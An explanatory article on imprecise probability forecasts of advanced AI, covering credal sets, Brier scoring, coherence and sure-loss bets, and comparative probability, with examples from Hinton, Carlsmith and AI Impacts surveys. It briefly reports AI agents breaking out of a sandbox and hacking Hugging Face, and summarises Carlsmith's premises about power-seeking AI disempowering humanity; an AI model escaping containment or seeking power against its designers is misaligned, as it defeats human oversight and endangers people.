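# Imprecise probability forecasts of advanced AI: coherence, scoring and comparison

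## What is an imprecise forecast, and how are ordinary forecasts scored?

A probability forecast states the chance of a future event as a number between 0 and 1. Most forecasters give one number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses the example of a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60%. An imprecise forecast contains more than one number, as when the meteorologist says "60% to 80%" and declines to pick a figure in that range. Philosophers and statisticians have worked on the theory of such forecasts, called imprecise probability, for more than four decades.

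Advanced AI is an obvious subject for imprecise forecasts. Nobody has a long record of comparable cases that would show how often a new technology matched human experts by a given year or escaped human control, and some of the best-known forecasters admit this. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. He then called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Someone who holds both views might reasonably prefer to give a range. That raises the questions of whether the evidence ever justifies a range and how anyone could tell a good range from a bad one.

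As an invented example, let E be the event that an AI system passes a stated test by the end of 2028, and suppose a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.2 to 0.6. A point forecast would instead give E a single probability, such as 0.4.

### Five meanings of "range"

Writers on AI use "range" for at least five different things, and only one of them is, as it stands, an imprecise forecast of an event.

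A *probability range* gives a lower and an upper probability for one event, as "0.2 to 0.6" does for E. In 2026, Hinton put the probability that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interview with the *Guardian*. Some forecasters state only one end. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted in the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Read literally, that covers everything from just above 0.1 up to 1, which is probably not what he meant. Both statements have the form of an imprecise forecast, but they may not be imprecise forecasts. It is unclear whether either man has a set of probabilities in mind or a single number that he would rather not pin down,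 and Hinton added that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen.

A *quantity interval* is an interval of dates, scores or amounts with a stated probability of containing the true value. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has given one for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. As of 2026, his 80% interval begins in 2027 and ends some time after 2050. Although the interval is wide, it comes from one precise probability distribution. If F(t) is the probability that such AI arrives on or before date t, the 80% interval runs from the date when F reaches 0.1 to the date when it reaches 0.9. F also has exactly one value at every date in between, so it gives a point forecast for any deadline. Kokotajlo's probability is about 27% for 2028 and reaches 50%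 in 2030.

A probability range needs more than one curve. Suppose the forecaster of E cannot choose between a curve that has risen to 0.2 by the end of 2028 and another that has risen to 0.6. Each curve has its own 80% interval of dates, but the range for E is the gap between the curves at one date. A reader cannot infer the width of one kind of range from the width of the other. For example, a forecaster may be certain that an AI system will first pass the test in 2028 or 2029 but have no view about which year. Her quantity interval is two years long, while her probability range for E is the *vacuous range*, 0 to 1, which carries no information about the event. Statisticians score quantity intervals by comparing them with a date or an amount that is later observed. They cannot score a probability range for E this way, because nobody ever observes the probability of E.

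The *spread of answers among experts* describes a group of people. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has insisted that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Together with Hubinger's figure, that gives a spread from about zero to above 10%, though part of the gap comes from their different deadlines. Experts can disagree widely even when each of them gives a single precise probability, and they would show no spread at all if they had all copied the same newspaper figure, however poor the evidence behind it. Singh and colleagues point out that one can read a set of probabilities as the collective report of several precise forecasters. That reading already involves a choice about how to pool their opinions.

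A *verbal band* is a word or phrase that stands for a range of probabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses these bands in its forecasts. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) calls the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely" in the period to 2027. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines the scale, which has seven bands, including "unlikely" (about 25% to 35%), "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%) and "likely" (about 55% to 75%). The government uses words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is.

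A band resembles a probability range, but its ends are fixed in advance. The analyst picks one of seven bands and cannot widen it when the evidence is poor. No single band fits the forecast for E, because its range of 0.2 to 0.6 touches four of them. The British system handles poor evidence separately, with a rating of high, moderate or low "analytical confidence" that depends on the sources, the rigour of the analysis and how fast the subject is changing. A British analyst can write "unlikely" with low confidence where an imprecise forecaster would widen the range.

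*Scenarios without probabilities* describe ways the future might go but not how likely each one is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up four for AI up to 2030, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress, which fed into the International AI Safety Report 2026. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* summarises them. To derive a probability for E, a reader needs to know how likely E is within each scenario and how much weight to give each scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that E has probability 0.05 if progress stalls, 0.2 if it slows, 0.6 if it continues and 0.95 if it accelerates. The overall probability of E is a weighted average of these. Without the weights, it could lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95, and the OECD's description of all four scenarios as plausible narrows that range very little.

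### Credal sets, bounds and partial orderings

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, begin by asking what it means to say that the probability of rain tomorrow is between 20% and 30%. The standard answer uses a *credal set*, which is the set of probability distributions that a forecaster does not rule out. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest (strictly, the infimum and supremum, since the set may approach a value without reaching it). The difference between them is the degree of imprecision. For an event E with a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.6, it is 0.4. The bounds for an event also determine the bounds for its opposite, so "not E" has a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. If the set contains only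 one distribution, the two bounds are equal and the forecaster is precise.

The set can represent different things. Fröhlich and Williamson contrast a coin with a fixed but unknown bias with a series of coins whose biases differ. In the first case, the set expresses missing knowledge. In the second, even a perfectly informed observer would need several probabilities to describe the series. The forecaster of E is closer to someone about to toss a single coin of unknown bias, but this comparison assumes that E has one true probability, which many theorists of probability would deny.

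A forecaster may be undecided between only two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.6, or may also leave open every value between them. Theorists often treat these two cases as the same. Singh and colleagues prove that, for any scoring rule and any report, both forecasters face the same minimum and maximum expected scores.

The credal set also contains more information than the ranges that summarise it. Let E* be the event that an AI system passes the same test by the end of 2030, and suppose its range is 0.3 to 0.7. This range overlaps with E's, so a reader who sees only the ranges cannot tell which event is more likely. But every distribution in the set gives E* at least as high a probability as E, because a system that passes by 2028 has also passed by 2030.

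That comparison is an example of a *partial ordering*. One event ranks at least as high as another if every distribution in the credal set gives it at least as high a probability. If the distributions disagree about which event is more probable, the two are not ranked. E ranks above throwing a six with a fair die, which has a probability of about 0.17, because even the lowest probability for E is higher. It ranks below any event with a known probability of 0.7. It can't be ranked against a fair coin landing heads, because some distributions in the set put E above 0.5 and others put it below. (A forecaster can also start from comparisons like these and never write down a credal set.) The same test applies to choices, including the choice of what to report. Singh and colleagues count one option as at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution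 in the set. For many pairs, neither option passes this test against the other, and the forecaster is left undecided.

### The Brier score

The theory of scoring point forecasts is well developed. The most familiar score is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If q is the forecast probability of an event E, and x is 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, the Brier score is (q − x)². It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster who reports 0.4 receives (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if E happens and 0.4² = 0.16 if it does not. A forecaster who reports 0.5 receives 0.25 either way.

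Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is 0.4 but is considering whether to report a different number. Her expected loss from any report is 0.4 times the loss if the event happens plus 0.6 times the loss if it doesn't.

| Report | Loss if E happens | Loss if E does not happen | Expected loss at an opinion of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
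| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The honest report has the lowest expected loss, and this holds for every opinion. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects to lose

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster's report, q, does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is a square, so it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score only by reporting p, and a scoring rule with this property is called *strictly proper*. Singh and colleagues define the same property for scores that count as rewards, where an honest report must maximise the expected score.

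An honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p expects a loss of p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this loss forms an arch that is zero at both ends and 0.25 in the middle. The expected loss from reporting q is the straight line that touches the arch at q. This tangent lies above the arch everywhere else, so a dishonest report always has a higher expected loss than an honest one. By a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, every strictly proper rule for point forecasts arises in this way from a strictly concave curve. The logarithmic score is another example, and its penalty is infinite if the event happens after the forecaster gave it a probability of zero.

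Many natural-looking scores fail the test. One example is the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. Under this score, a forecaster who believes 0.4 and reports it expects to lose 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, while reporting 0 lowers the expected loss to 0.40. Anyone who thinks the event's probability is below one half minimizes their expected loss by reporting that it is impossible.

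Under a strictly proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score, judged by their own probabilities, only by reporting those probabilities honestly. An honest forecast can still score worse on a single event. If E does not happen, someone who rashly said 0 beats someone who honestly said 0.4. The incentive to be honest also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, and public forecasters often have other aims. In the interview that 凤凰网 reports, Hinton says he wants to show that the risk is serious, and compares it to a car that nobody would get into after hearing it had a 10% chance of rolling over. A number given as a warning may still be sincere, but a scoring rule gives the forecaster no particular reason to make it exact.

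### Calibration and sharpness

A single score depends heavily on luck, so forecasters are usually judged on a long record. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events given a probability of 0.7 should happen. *Sharpness* is how close the forecasts lie to 0 and 1. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 0.4 every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are of little use, and her average Brier score is 0.24. A second forecaster gives 0.7 to 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 happen. He is also calibrated, but sharper, and his average is 0.15. A third who rounded those forecasts to 1 and 0 would be sharper still but badly calibrated, with an average of 0.20. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and sharpness. Fröhlich and Williamson regard proper scoring and calibration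 as serving separate goals that agree for point forecasts but may conflict for imprecise ones.

### One event and one outcome

E is not part of any such record. It will either happen by the start of 2029 or not, and neither result would contradict "0.2 to 0.6", because events with probabilities in that range often happen and often fail to happen. A single outcome can't contradict a verbal band such as "unlikely" either. Hinton mentions a recent case in which AI agents broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even if a critic counted this as the kind of fully automated advanced attack that the NCSC thought unlikely, the case would not contradict the NCSC's judgement, because something with a probability of 25% to 35% happens about three times in ten.

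A single outcome cannot refute a point forecast of 0.4 or a range of 0.2 to 0.6. But the point forecast still receives a definite loss, 0.36 if E happens and 0.16 if it does not, under a rule that gave the forecaster a reason to be honest beforehand. Applying the same formula to the range gives a range of losses, from 0.16 to 0.64 if E happens and from 0.04 to 0.36 if it does not. Someone has to decide which of those figures counts, and several impossibility theorems limit what any such decision can achieve. A forecast of "0.1 to 0.9", or even "0 to 1", would also be just as safe from contradiction as "0.2 to 0.6", whether or not E happens.

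## When are probability ranges coherent?

A forecast for one event, whether a point or a range, can't contradict itself, but several forecasts about connected events can contradict each other. Someone who gives E a probability of 0.6 and "not E" a probability of 0.7 has made a mistake, which we can detect without waiting until 2029 to learn the outcome. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined this kind of mistake in two ways, one based on bets and the other on scores, and proved that the same forecasts are mistaken under both definitions.

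### Two tests for point forecasts

The first test treats a point forecast as a price. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane describe it as a game. For each event, a bookmaker posts a price for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. An opponent then chooses how many tickets to buy or sell, and the bookmaker must trade at the posted price. If the bookmaker buys α tickets at price P (a negative α means that she sells), she gains α(x − P), where x is the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as in the Brier score. Her prices are incoherent if the opponent can find a finite set of trades that gives her a *sure loss*, meaning that she loses at least some fixed positive amount in every possible outcome.

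Seidenfeld and colleagues use prices of 0.6 for an event and 0.7 for its complement. The opponent makes the bookmaker buy one ticket on each. She pays 1.30 and gets back 1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 0.30 either way. If she had posted 0.6 and 0.3, the opponent would have bought both tickets from her and gained 0.10. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1. De Finetti's general result is that a set of prices avoids sure loss if and only if some probability distribution gives every event its posted price as its probability.

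De Finetti came to dislike that the game lets the bookmaker base her prices on her opponent's opinions instead of reporting her own. Suppose her fair price for an event is 0.50 and she is confident that her opponent's is 0.75. She can post 0.70, expecting to sell tickets for more than she thinks they are worth, and give everyone else a false idea of what she believes.

In his second test, which has no opponent, the forecaster receives a Brier score for each forecast, and her total loss is the sum of the scores. Her forecasts are incoherent if some rival set *dominates* them, meaning that it has a smaller total loss in every possible outcome. For example, forecasts of 0.6 for E and 0.7 for not-E lose 0.4² + 0.7² = 0.65 if E happens and 0.6² + 0.3² = 0.45 if it does not. Forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 lose 0.605 and 0.405, which is 0.045 less in both cases.

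Plotting the forecast for E on the horizontal axis and the forecast for "not E" on the vertical axis shows where the better pair comes from. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the total Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they lie on the straight line between the two outcomes. The pair (0.6, 0.7) adds up to 1.3, so it lies off the line. Subtracting half of the excess, 0.15, from each forecast gives the nearest point on the line, (0.45, 0.55). By Pythagoras, this move reduces the squared distance to each outcome by the square of its length, 2 × 0.15² = 0.045.

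The same argument works for any finite number of events, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane explain in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. The possible outcomes are the corners of a flat-sided shape that contains all the coherent forecasts. Moving a forecast that lies outside the shape to the nearest point on it brings the forecast closer to every corner.

No other set of forecasts dominates a coherent one. A coherent set agrees with some probability distribution, and because the Brier score is strictly proper, no other set has a lower expected loss under that distribution. A set with a smaller loss in every outcome would have a lower expected loss, so no such set exists.

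The same results hold for other continuous, strictly proper scores, but they can differ for discontinuous ones. Seidenfeld and colleagues add a penalty of 0.5 to the Brier score whenever a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half. Under that rule, the pair 0.55 and 0.65 dominates the incoherent pair 0.6 and 0.7, but it is also incoherent, and no coherent pair dominates 0.6 and 0.7.

### Separate prices for buying and selling

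According to Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011) in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, de Finetti wrote little about imprecise probabilities, and most of it was critical. But his betting game adapts to them easily. The statisticians Cedric Smith, in the 1960s, and Peter Walley, whose 1991 book became the standard treatment, let the forecaster name two prices. Her lower probability is the highest price at which she will buy a ticket, and her upper probability is the lowest price at which she will sell one. A forecaster who gives E a range of 0.2 to 0.6 will buy a ticket on E for 0.20 or less and sell one for 0.60 or more, but at 0.40 she will do neither.

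A set of ranges *avoids sure loss* if no combination of trades at the stated prices costs the forecaster money in every outcome. This holds when at least one probability distribution fits inside all the ranges.

*Coherence* is a stronger requirement than avoiding a certain loss of money. Ranges are coherent if the bounds for each event match the lowest and highest probabilities it gets from the distributions that fit inside all the ranges. A bound that lies further out is loose. A loose bound doesn't expose a forecaster to a certain loss, but it means she has missed something that follows from her other forecasts.

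### Three possible dates

Suppose the forecaster divides the future into three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen: E, a first pass between 2029 and 2035, and no pass by the end of 2035. The table shows three sets of ranges she might give, using invented numbers.

| Outcome | Coherent | One loose bound | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (by the end of 2028) | 0.2–0.6 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.5–0.6 |
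| 2029 to 2035 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.3–0.3 |
| Later or never | 0.3–0.5 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Sum of lower bounds | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Sum of upper bounds | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

For outcomes like these, ranges avoid sure loss when the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. The third set fails because its lower bounds add up to more than 1. At those prices, the forecaster will buy all three tickets for 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 1.10, and only one will pay.

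Upper bounds can be too low in the same way. In one example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, each of three outcomes has a range of 0.05 to 0.30. A forecaster who sells one ticket on each outcome at 0.30 collects 0.90 and is certain to pay out 1.

The ranges are coherent if, when any outcome is set at either of its bounds, the other two can take values within their ranges that bring the total to 1. In the first column, E can be 0.6 because the other outcomes can be as low as 0.1 and 0.3, and it can be 0.2 because they can be as high as 0.3 and 0.5. The other four bounds can also be reached.

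In the second column, "later or never" has an upper bound of 0.8. But the other two outcomes have a combined probability of at least 0.3, so no distribution in the credal set can give "later or never" more than 0.7, and the bound tightens to that figure. The forecaster's buying prices imply the same bound. She will buy a ticket on E for 0.20 and one on 2029 to 2035 for 0.10. Together these cost 0.30 and pay 1 unless the outcome is "later or never", so she either gains 0.70 or loses 0.30. She would gain or lose the same amounts by selling a ticket on "later or never" for 0.70. She is therefore in effect willing to sell that ticket for 0.70, even though she has announced a minimum price of 0.80.

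Tightening can change a forecast substantially. Seidenfeld and colleagues also consider three outcomes, each with a range of 0.10 to 0.35. A probability of one third for each outcome fits these ranges, so there is no sure loss. But any two outcomes can have a combined probability of at most 0.70, so the third must have at least 0.30. Tightening therefore raises each lower bound from 0.10 to 0.30 and narrows each range from a width of 0.25 to 0.05.

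Forecasts for several deadlines need the same check. In the coherent column, "later or never" has a range of 0.3 to 0.5, so a pass by the end of 2035 must have a range of 0.5 to 0.7. Adding up the first two rows gives a wider range, 0.3 to 0.9. When deadlines overlap, a pass by the later one can't be less probable than a pass by the earlier one. If a forecaster gave 0.2 to 0.6 for a pass by 2028 and 0.1 to 0.5 for a pass by 2030, some distributions would fit both ranges, but the first upper bound should fall to 0.5 and the second lower bound should rise to 0.2. A forecaster who only ranks outcomes must also satisfy consistency conditions, but they don't involve prices.

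### Chains of conditional steps

Many forecasts about advanced AI concern an outcome that requires several steps to happen in order. Forecasters usually estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and then multiply these probabilities.

De Finetti's game handles conditional forecasts with bets that are called off if the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster posts a price of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B conditional on A. To be coherent, she must then price "A and B" at 0.25. If she posts 0.40 instead, an opponent can sell her a ticket on "A and B" at that price, buy the conditional ticket on B from her for 0.50, and buy half a ticket on A from her for 0.25. She loses 0.15 whether A fails, A happens without B, or both happen.

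Multiplying the lower bounds of the steps' ranges gives the lowest probability for the conclusion that the steps allow, and multiplying the upper bounds gives the highest. If each of six steps has a range of 0.5 to 0.8, the conclusion has a range of 0.5⁶ to 0.8⁶, or about 0.016 to 0.26. The gap between the bounds shrinks from 0.30 for a single step to about 0.25 for the conclusion, but the ratio between them grows from 1.6 to almost 17, so whether the conclusion is more imprecise than a single step depends on the measure. For a very serious outcome, the ratio is probably the more useful measure, since risks of 1.6% and 26% could call for quite different precautions.

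The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made an estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. He gave each of six premises a single probability, conditional on the premises before it.

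| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic position | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
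| Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways and cause very great damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Carlsmith's point forecasts for the premises multiply to about 5%, so they are coherent with a 5% probability for the conclusion. He described the forecasts as rough, and the result is sensitive to them. If each premise's probability could be up to ten percentage points lower or higher (an invented margin, with the last premise capped at 1), the conclusion's probability would lie between about 1.6% and 12.7%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

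The wide range assumes that all six premises can take their lowest values together, or their highest. A forecaster may accept 0.5 for any one premise but think it absurd to accept 0.5 for all six, and she can then coherently state a narrower range for the conclusion. If each premise has a range of 0.5 to 0.8, a range of 0.05 to 0.15 for the conclusion is coherent, because each premise can still reach both of its bounds if the others adjust. She can't give the conclusion a lower bound of 0.3, because no permitted combination of values produces a probability that high, and betting at that price would expose her to a sure loss. Multiplying the bounds gives the widest range that the premises allow, and a forecaster who wants to claim less uncertainty should say which combinations of values she rules out.

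### Do surveys of AI researchers reveal incoherence?

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will reach two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concern what is feasible, so slow adoption should not affect the answers.

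An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so anyone who expects machines to be able to do every task by some date should expect them to be able to do every occupation at about the same time, if not earlier. The researchers instead gave much later dates for occupations. The first three rows of the table come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The last comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

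| Survey | 50% chance of machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap has narrowed but is still very large. Anyone who held both of the newest views and accepted that mastering all tasks includes mastering all occupations would be open to a sure loss. She would pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if machine intelligence arrives by 2042. She would also sell a similar ticket on full automation for less than 0.50, because her probability of full automation doesn't reach one half until 2098. Suppose she sells it for 0.20. She then loses 0.30 if both milestones arrive by 2042, because the payouts cancel, and the same amount if neither does. If only full automation arrives by then, she loses 1.30.

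But coherence is a test of one forecaster's opinions, and the survey doesn't show that any one person holds both of these. AI Impacts asked only some participants the machine-intelligence question. In 2023 it received 1,714 answers to that question and 774 to the one on full automation. So every respondent could be coherent even if the two averages contradict each other.

The questions differ in other ways too. Grace and colleagues point out that only the machine-intelligence question included the assumption that scientific activity continues without major disruption. People answering about full automation had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought about which occupation would be among the last to be automated. The group says it does not know what explains the gap, and according to Portfolio it is still unsure in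 the newest edition.

The assumption about disruption probably can't explain much of the gap. Suppose again that the probability of full automation by 2042 is 0.20, and that it would be at least 0.50 without a major disruption to science. A coherent forecaster would have to give such a disruption a probability of at least 0.60. The earlier questions about particular jobs are a more plausible cause, since someone who has just thought hard about surgery may find "all occupations" more demanding than "all tasks".

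Part of the gap may come from how the answers are analysed. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. The 2023 survey's date for full automation is 93 years after the survey, but one version usually asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years. For people who received those dates, all probabilities beyond 50 years come from the fitted curve.

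A second gap is harder to explain by different definitions. AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways. In the *fixed-years* version, respondents give the probability that the milestone will be reached by a stated year. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they give the year by which the probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. Both sets of answers describe points on the same curve of probability over time. In 2023, the 50% point for machine intelligence was 34 years away for people who gave probabilities and 17 years away for people who gave years. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

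Here too, different people gave the two sets of answers, because each participant saw only one version throughout. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions on average, and a twofold difference must come largely from how the questions were asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

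Even one person who gave both answers would not strictly have contradicted herself. A probability of 0.5 at both 17 and 34 years is coherent if she thinks that machine intelligence has no chance of arriving in between. Hardly anyone can believe that, so a better explanation is that many respondents have no settled curve in mind and construct an answer when asked. The survey doesn't show how many of them would be incoherent, because that would require asking the same person both questions, ideally with a chance to reconsider.

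A respondent in that position might do better to give a range that includes both answers. That would remove the conflict, but the range would reflect the respondent's reaction to a questionnaire, and perhaps not the quality of the evidence on AI at all.

### The vacuous range always passes

Someone who gives 0 to 1 for every uncertain event can never be incoherent. Her credal set contains every distribution, so each bound is as tight as that set allows. She will pay nothing for any ticket and sell none for less than its full payout, so no opponent can make her lose money. Her six-step argument also gives 0 to 1 for its conclusion. Her answers about tasks and occupations would be the same under any wording, so no survey would find a framing effect in them.

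De Finetti's second test does not protect against this either, at least in its simplest extension to ranges. Seidenfeld and colleagues try penalising only the upper bound when an event happens and only the lower bound when it does not. The vacuous range then has no loss whatever happens and dominates every range that excludes both 0 and 1. To keep the test useful, they count a rival as dominating only if it is at least as informative as the forecast it beats, so they need a separate measure of informativeness.

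Coherence also permits less extreme evasions. A forecaster who would buy a ticket on E at 0.20 and sell one at 0.60 can announce a range of 0.1 to 0.9 and remain coherent. If she has also published the ranges for the other two dates, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.5, both of her new bounds for E are loose and a careful reader will notice. She can remove the looseness by widening the other two ranges.

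## Can a forecaster rank outcomes without giving numbers?

De Finetti's bets and scores require numbers, and a forecaster who prefers ranges must still choose the endpoints. She might not know whether her lower probability for E should be 0.2 or 0.15, yet be sure that an AI system is more likely to pass the test by the end of 2028 than in the three years after that. The theory of comparative probability starts from such judgements. Its basic statement is "A is at least as likely as B", and any numbers must be derived from a collection of these statements.

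Forecasters often judge one outcome more likely than another without giving numbers. Alon and Lehrer (2012), in *Subjective multi-prior probability*, give the example of US intelligence estimates, where it is natural to ask whether democracy or a military regime is more likely in Libya. Konek explains in *Comparative Probabilities* that, for de Finetti, thinking A more likely than B is roughly preferring a dollar bet on A to a dollar bet on B. Other theorists treat the judgement as an opinion separate from any preference, so someone who is indifferent to every prize can still hold it.

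Comparisons may also be easier to make than estimates. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge various quantities. Comparing two items was typically faster than putting a number on one, and the answers were less noisy. But each comparison carried less information, so comparing led to smaller errors only in tasks where the noise in the comparisons was low enough. Whether this holds for forecasts of advanced AI is an open question.

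### When does a ranking fit a probability distribution?

De Finetti proposed five axioms for a ranking of events:

- The certain event ranks strictly above the impossible one.
- Every event ranks at least as high as the impossible one.
- If A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C (transitivity).
- For any two events, at least one ranks at least as high as the other (completeness).
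- If C cannot happen together with A or with B, then A ranks at least as high as B exactly when "A or C" ranks at least as high as "B or C" (additivity).

Any ranking that comes from a probability distribution obeys all five. De Finetti conjectured that the reverse also holds, so that every ranking obeying the axioms fits some distribution. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved him wrong with an example that has five possible outcomes, a to e, exactly one of which will happen. As Konek sets it out, their ranking includes these judgements:

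- d is likelier than "a or c".
- "b or c" is likelier than "a or d".
- "a or e" is likelier than "c or d".

If a distribution fits the ranking, the probabilities on the left must add up to more than those on the right. The left sides contain each of the five outcomes once, while the right sides contain a, c and d twice each. Subtracting a + c + d from both totals leaves b + e > a + c + d. But Kraft and colleagues' ranking puts "a, c or d" above "b or e", so no distribution fits it.

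An example shows why the axioms miss this. If outcomes a to e have weights 10, 22, 30, 41 and 64, and events are ranked by total weight, the three judgements above all hold, by 41 to 40, 52 to 51 and 74 to 71. "b or e" weighs 86, "a, c or d" weighs 81, and no other event falls between them. Swapping only those two events in the ranking preserves transitivity, because they were neighbours. It also preserves additivity, because the two events share no outcome and together cover all five, so no outcome can be added to both or removed from both.

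Scott's 1964 condition, *finite cancellation*, closes the gap. It applies to two lists of events that have the same length and contain each outcome the same number of times as each other. The events are paired off, one from each list. If the first list's event ranks at least as high as its partner in every pair except the last, then the second list's event must rank at least as high in the last pair. In the five-outcome example, the first list is d, "b or c", "a or e" and "a, c or d", and the second is "a or c", "a or d", "c or d" and "b or e". Each list contains a, c and d twice and b and e once. The first list's event ranks higher in the first three pairs, so the condition requires "b or e" to rank at least as high as "a, c or d", but in the example it ranks lower.

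A forecaster who breaks the condition can be led into a sure loss, as in de Finetti's betting game. If she agrees with the five-outcome ranking and holds a ticket on each event in the second list, she would pay a small fee to exchange each ticket for one on the event's partner. After four exchanges, her new tickets together pay exactly what the old ones did, whatever happens, and she has lost the fees.

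A complete ranking of finitely many events fits some probability distribution exactly when it satisfies both Scott's condition and the simpler axioms. The counterexample requires lists of four events, but de Finetti's own axioms capture cancellation only for lists of up to three, according to *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023).

### Leaving pairs uncompared

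An imprecise forecaster wants to give up completeness, the axiom that every pair of outcomes can be ranked by confidence, with ties allowed. Konek says that he is neither more nor less confident that copper will cost over £2 a pound in 2025 than that nickel will cost over £3, and that he isn't equally confident of both, because he has no opinion on how they compare. A single probability distribution can't describe his confidence, because it ranks every pair.

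Without completeness, Scott's finite cancellation condition is too weak to detect every comparison a forecaster is committed to. Suppose exactly one of four companies, W, X, Y and Z, will be first to build a system that passes the test. A forecaster judges "W or Y" at least as likely as "X or Z", and "W or Z" at least as likely as "X or Y", but declines to compare W with X. Adding the probabilities in her two judgements gives 2W + Y + Z on one side and 2X + Y + Z on the other, so every distribution that respects both judgements makes W at least as probable as X. She is therefore already committed to that comparison. Scott's condition doesn't detect this, because the two lists of events balance only if the pair W and X appears in them twice.

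Alon and Lehrer's *generalised finite cancellation* allows for this. The last pair may now appear any number of times. If the forecaster ranks the first list's event at least as high as the second's in every other pair, she must rank the second list's event at least as high in the repeated pair. The condition forbids contradictions and also requires her to accept rankings that follow from those she has already made.

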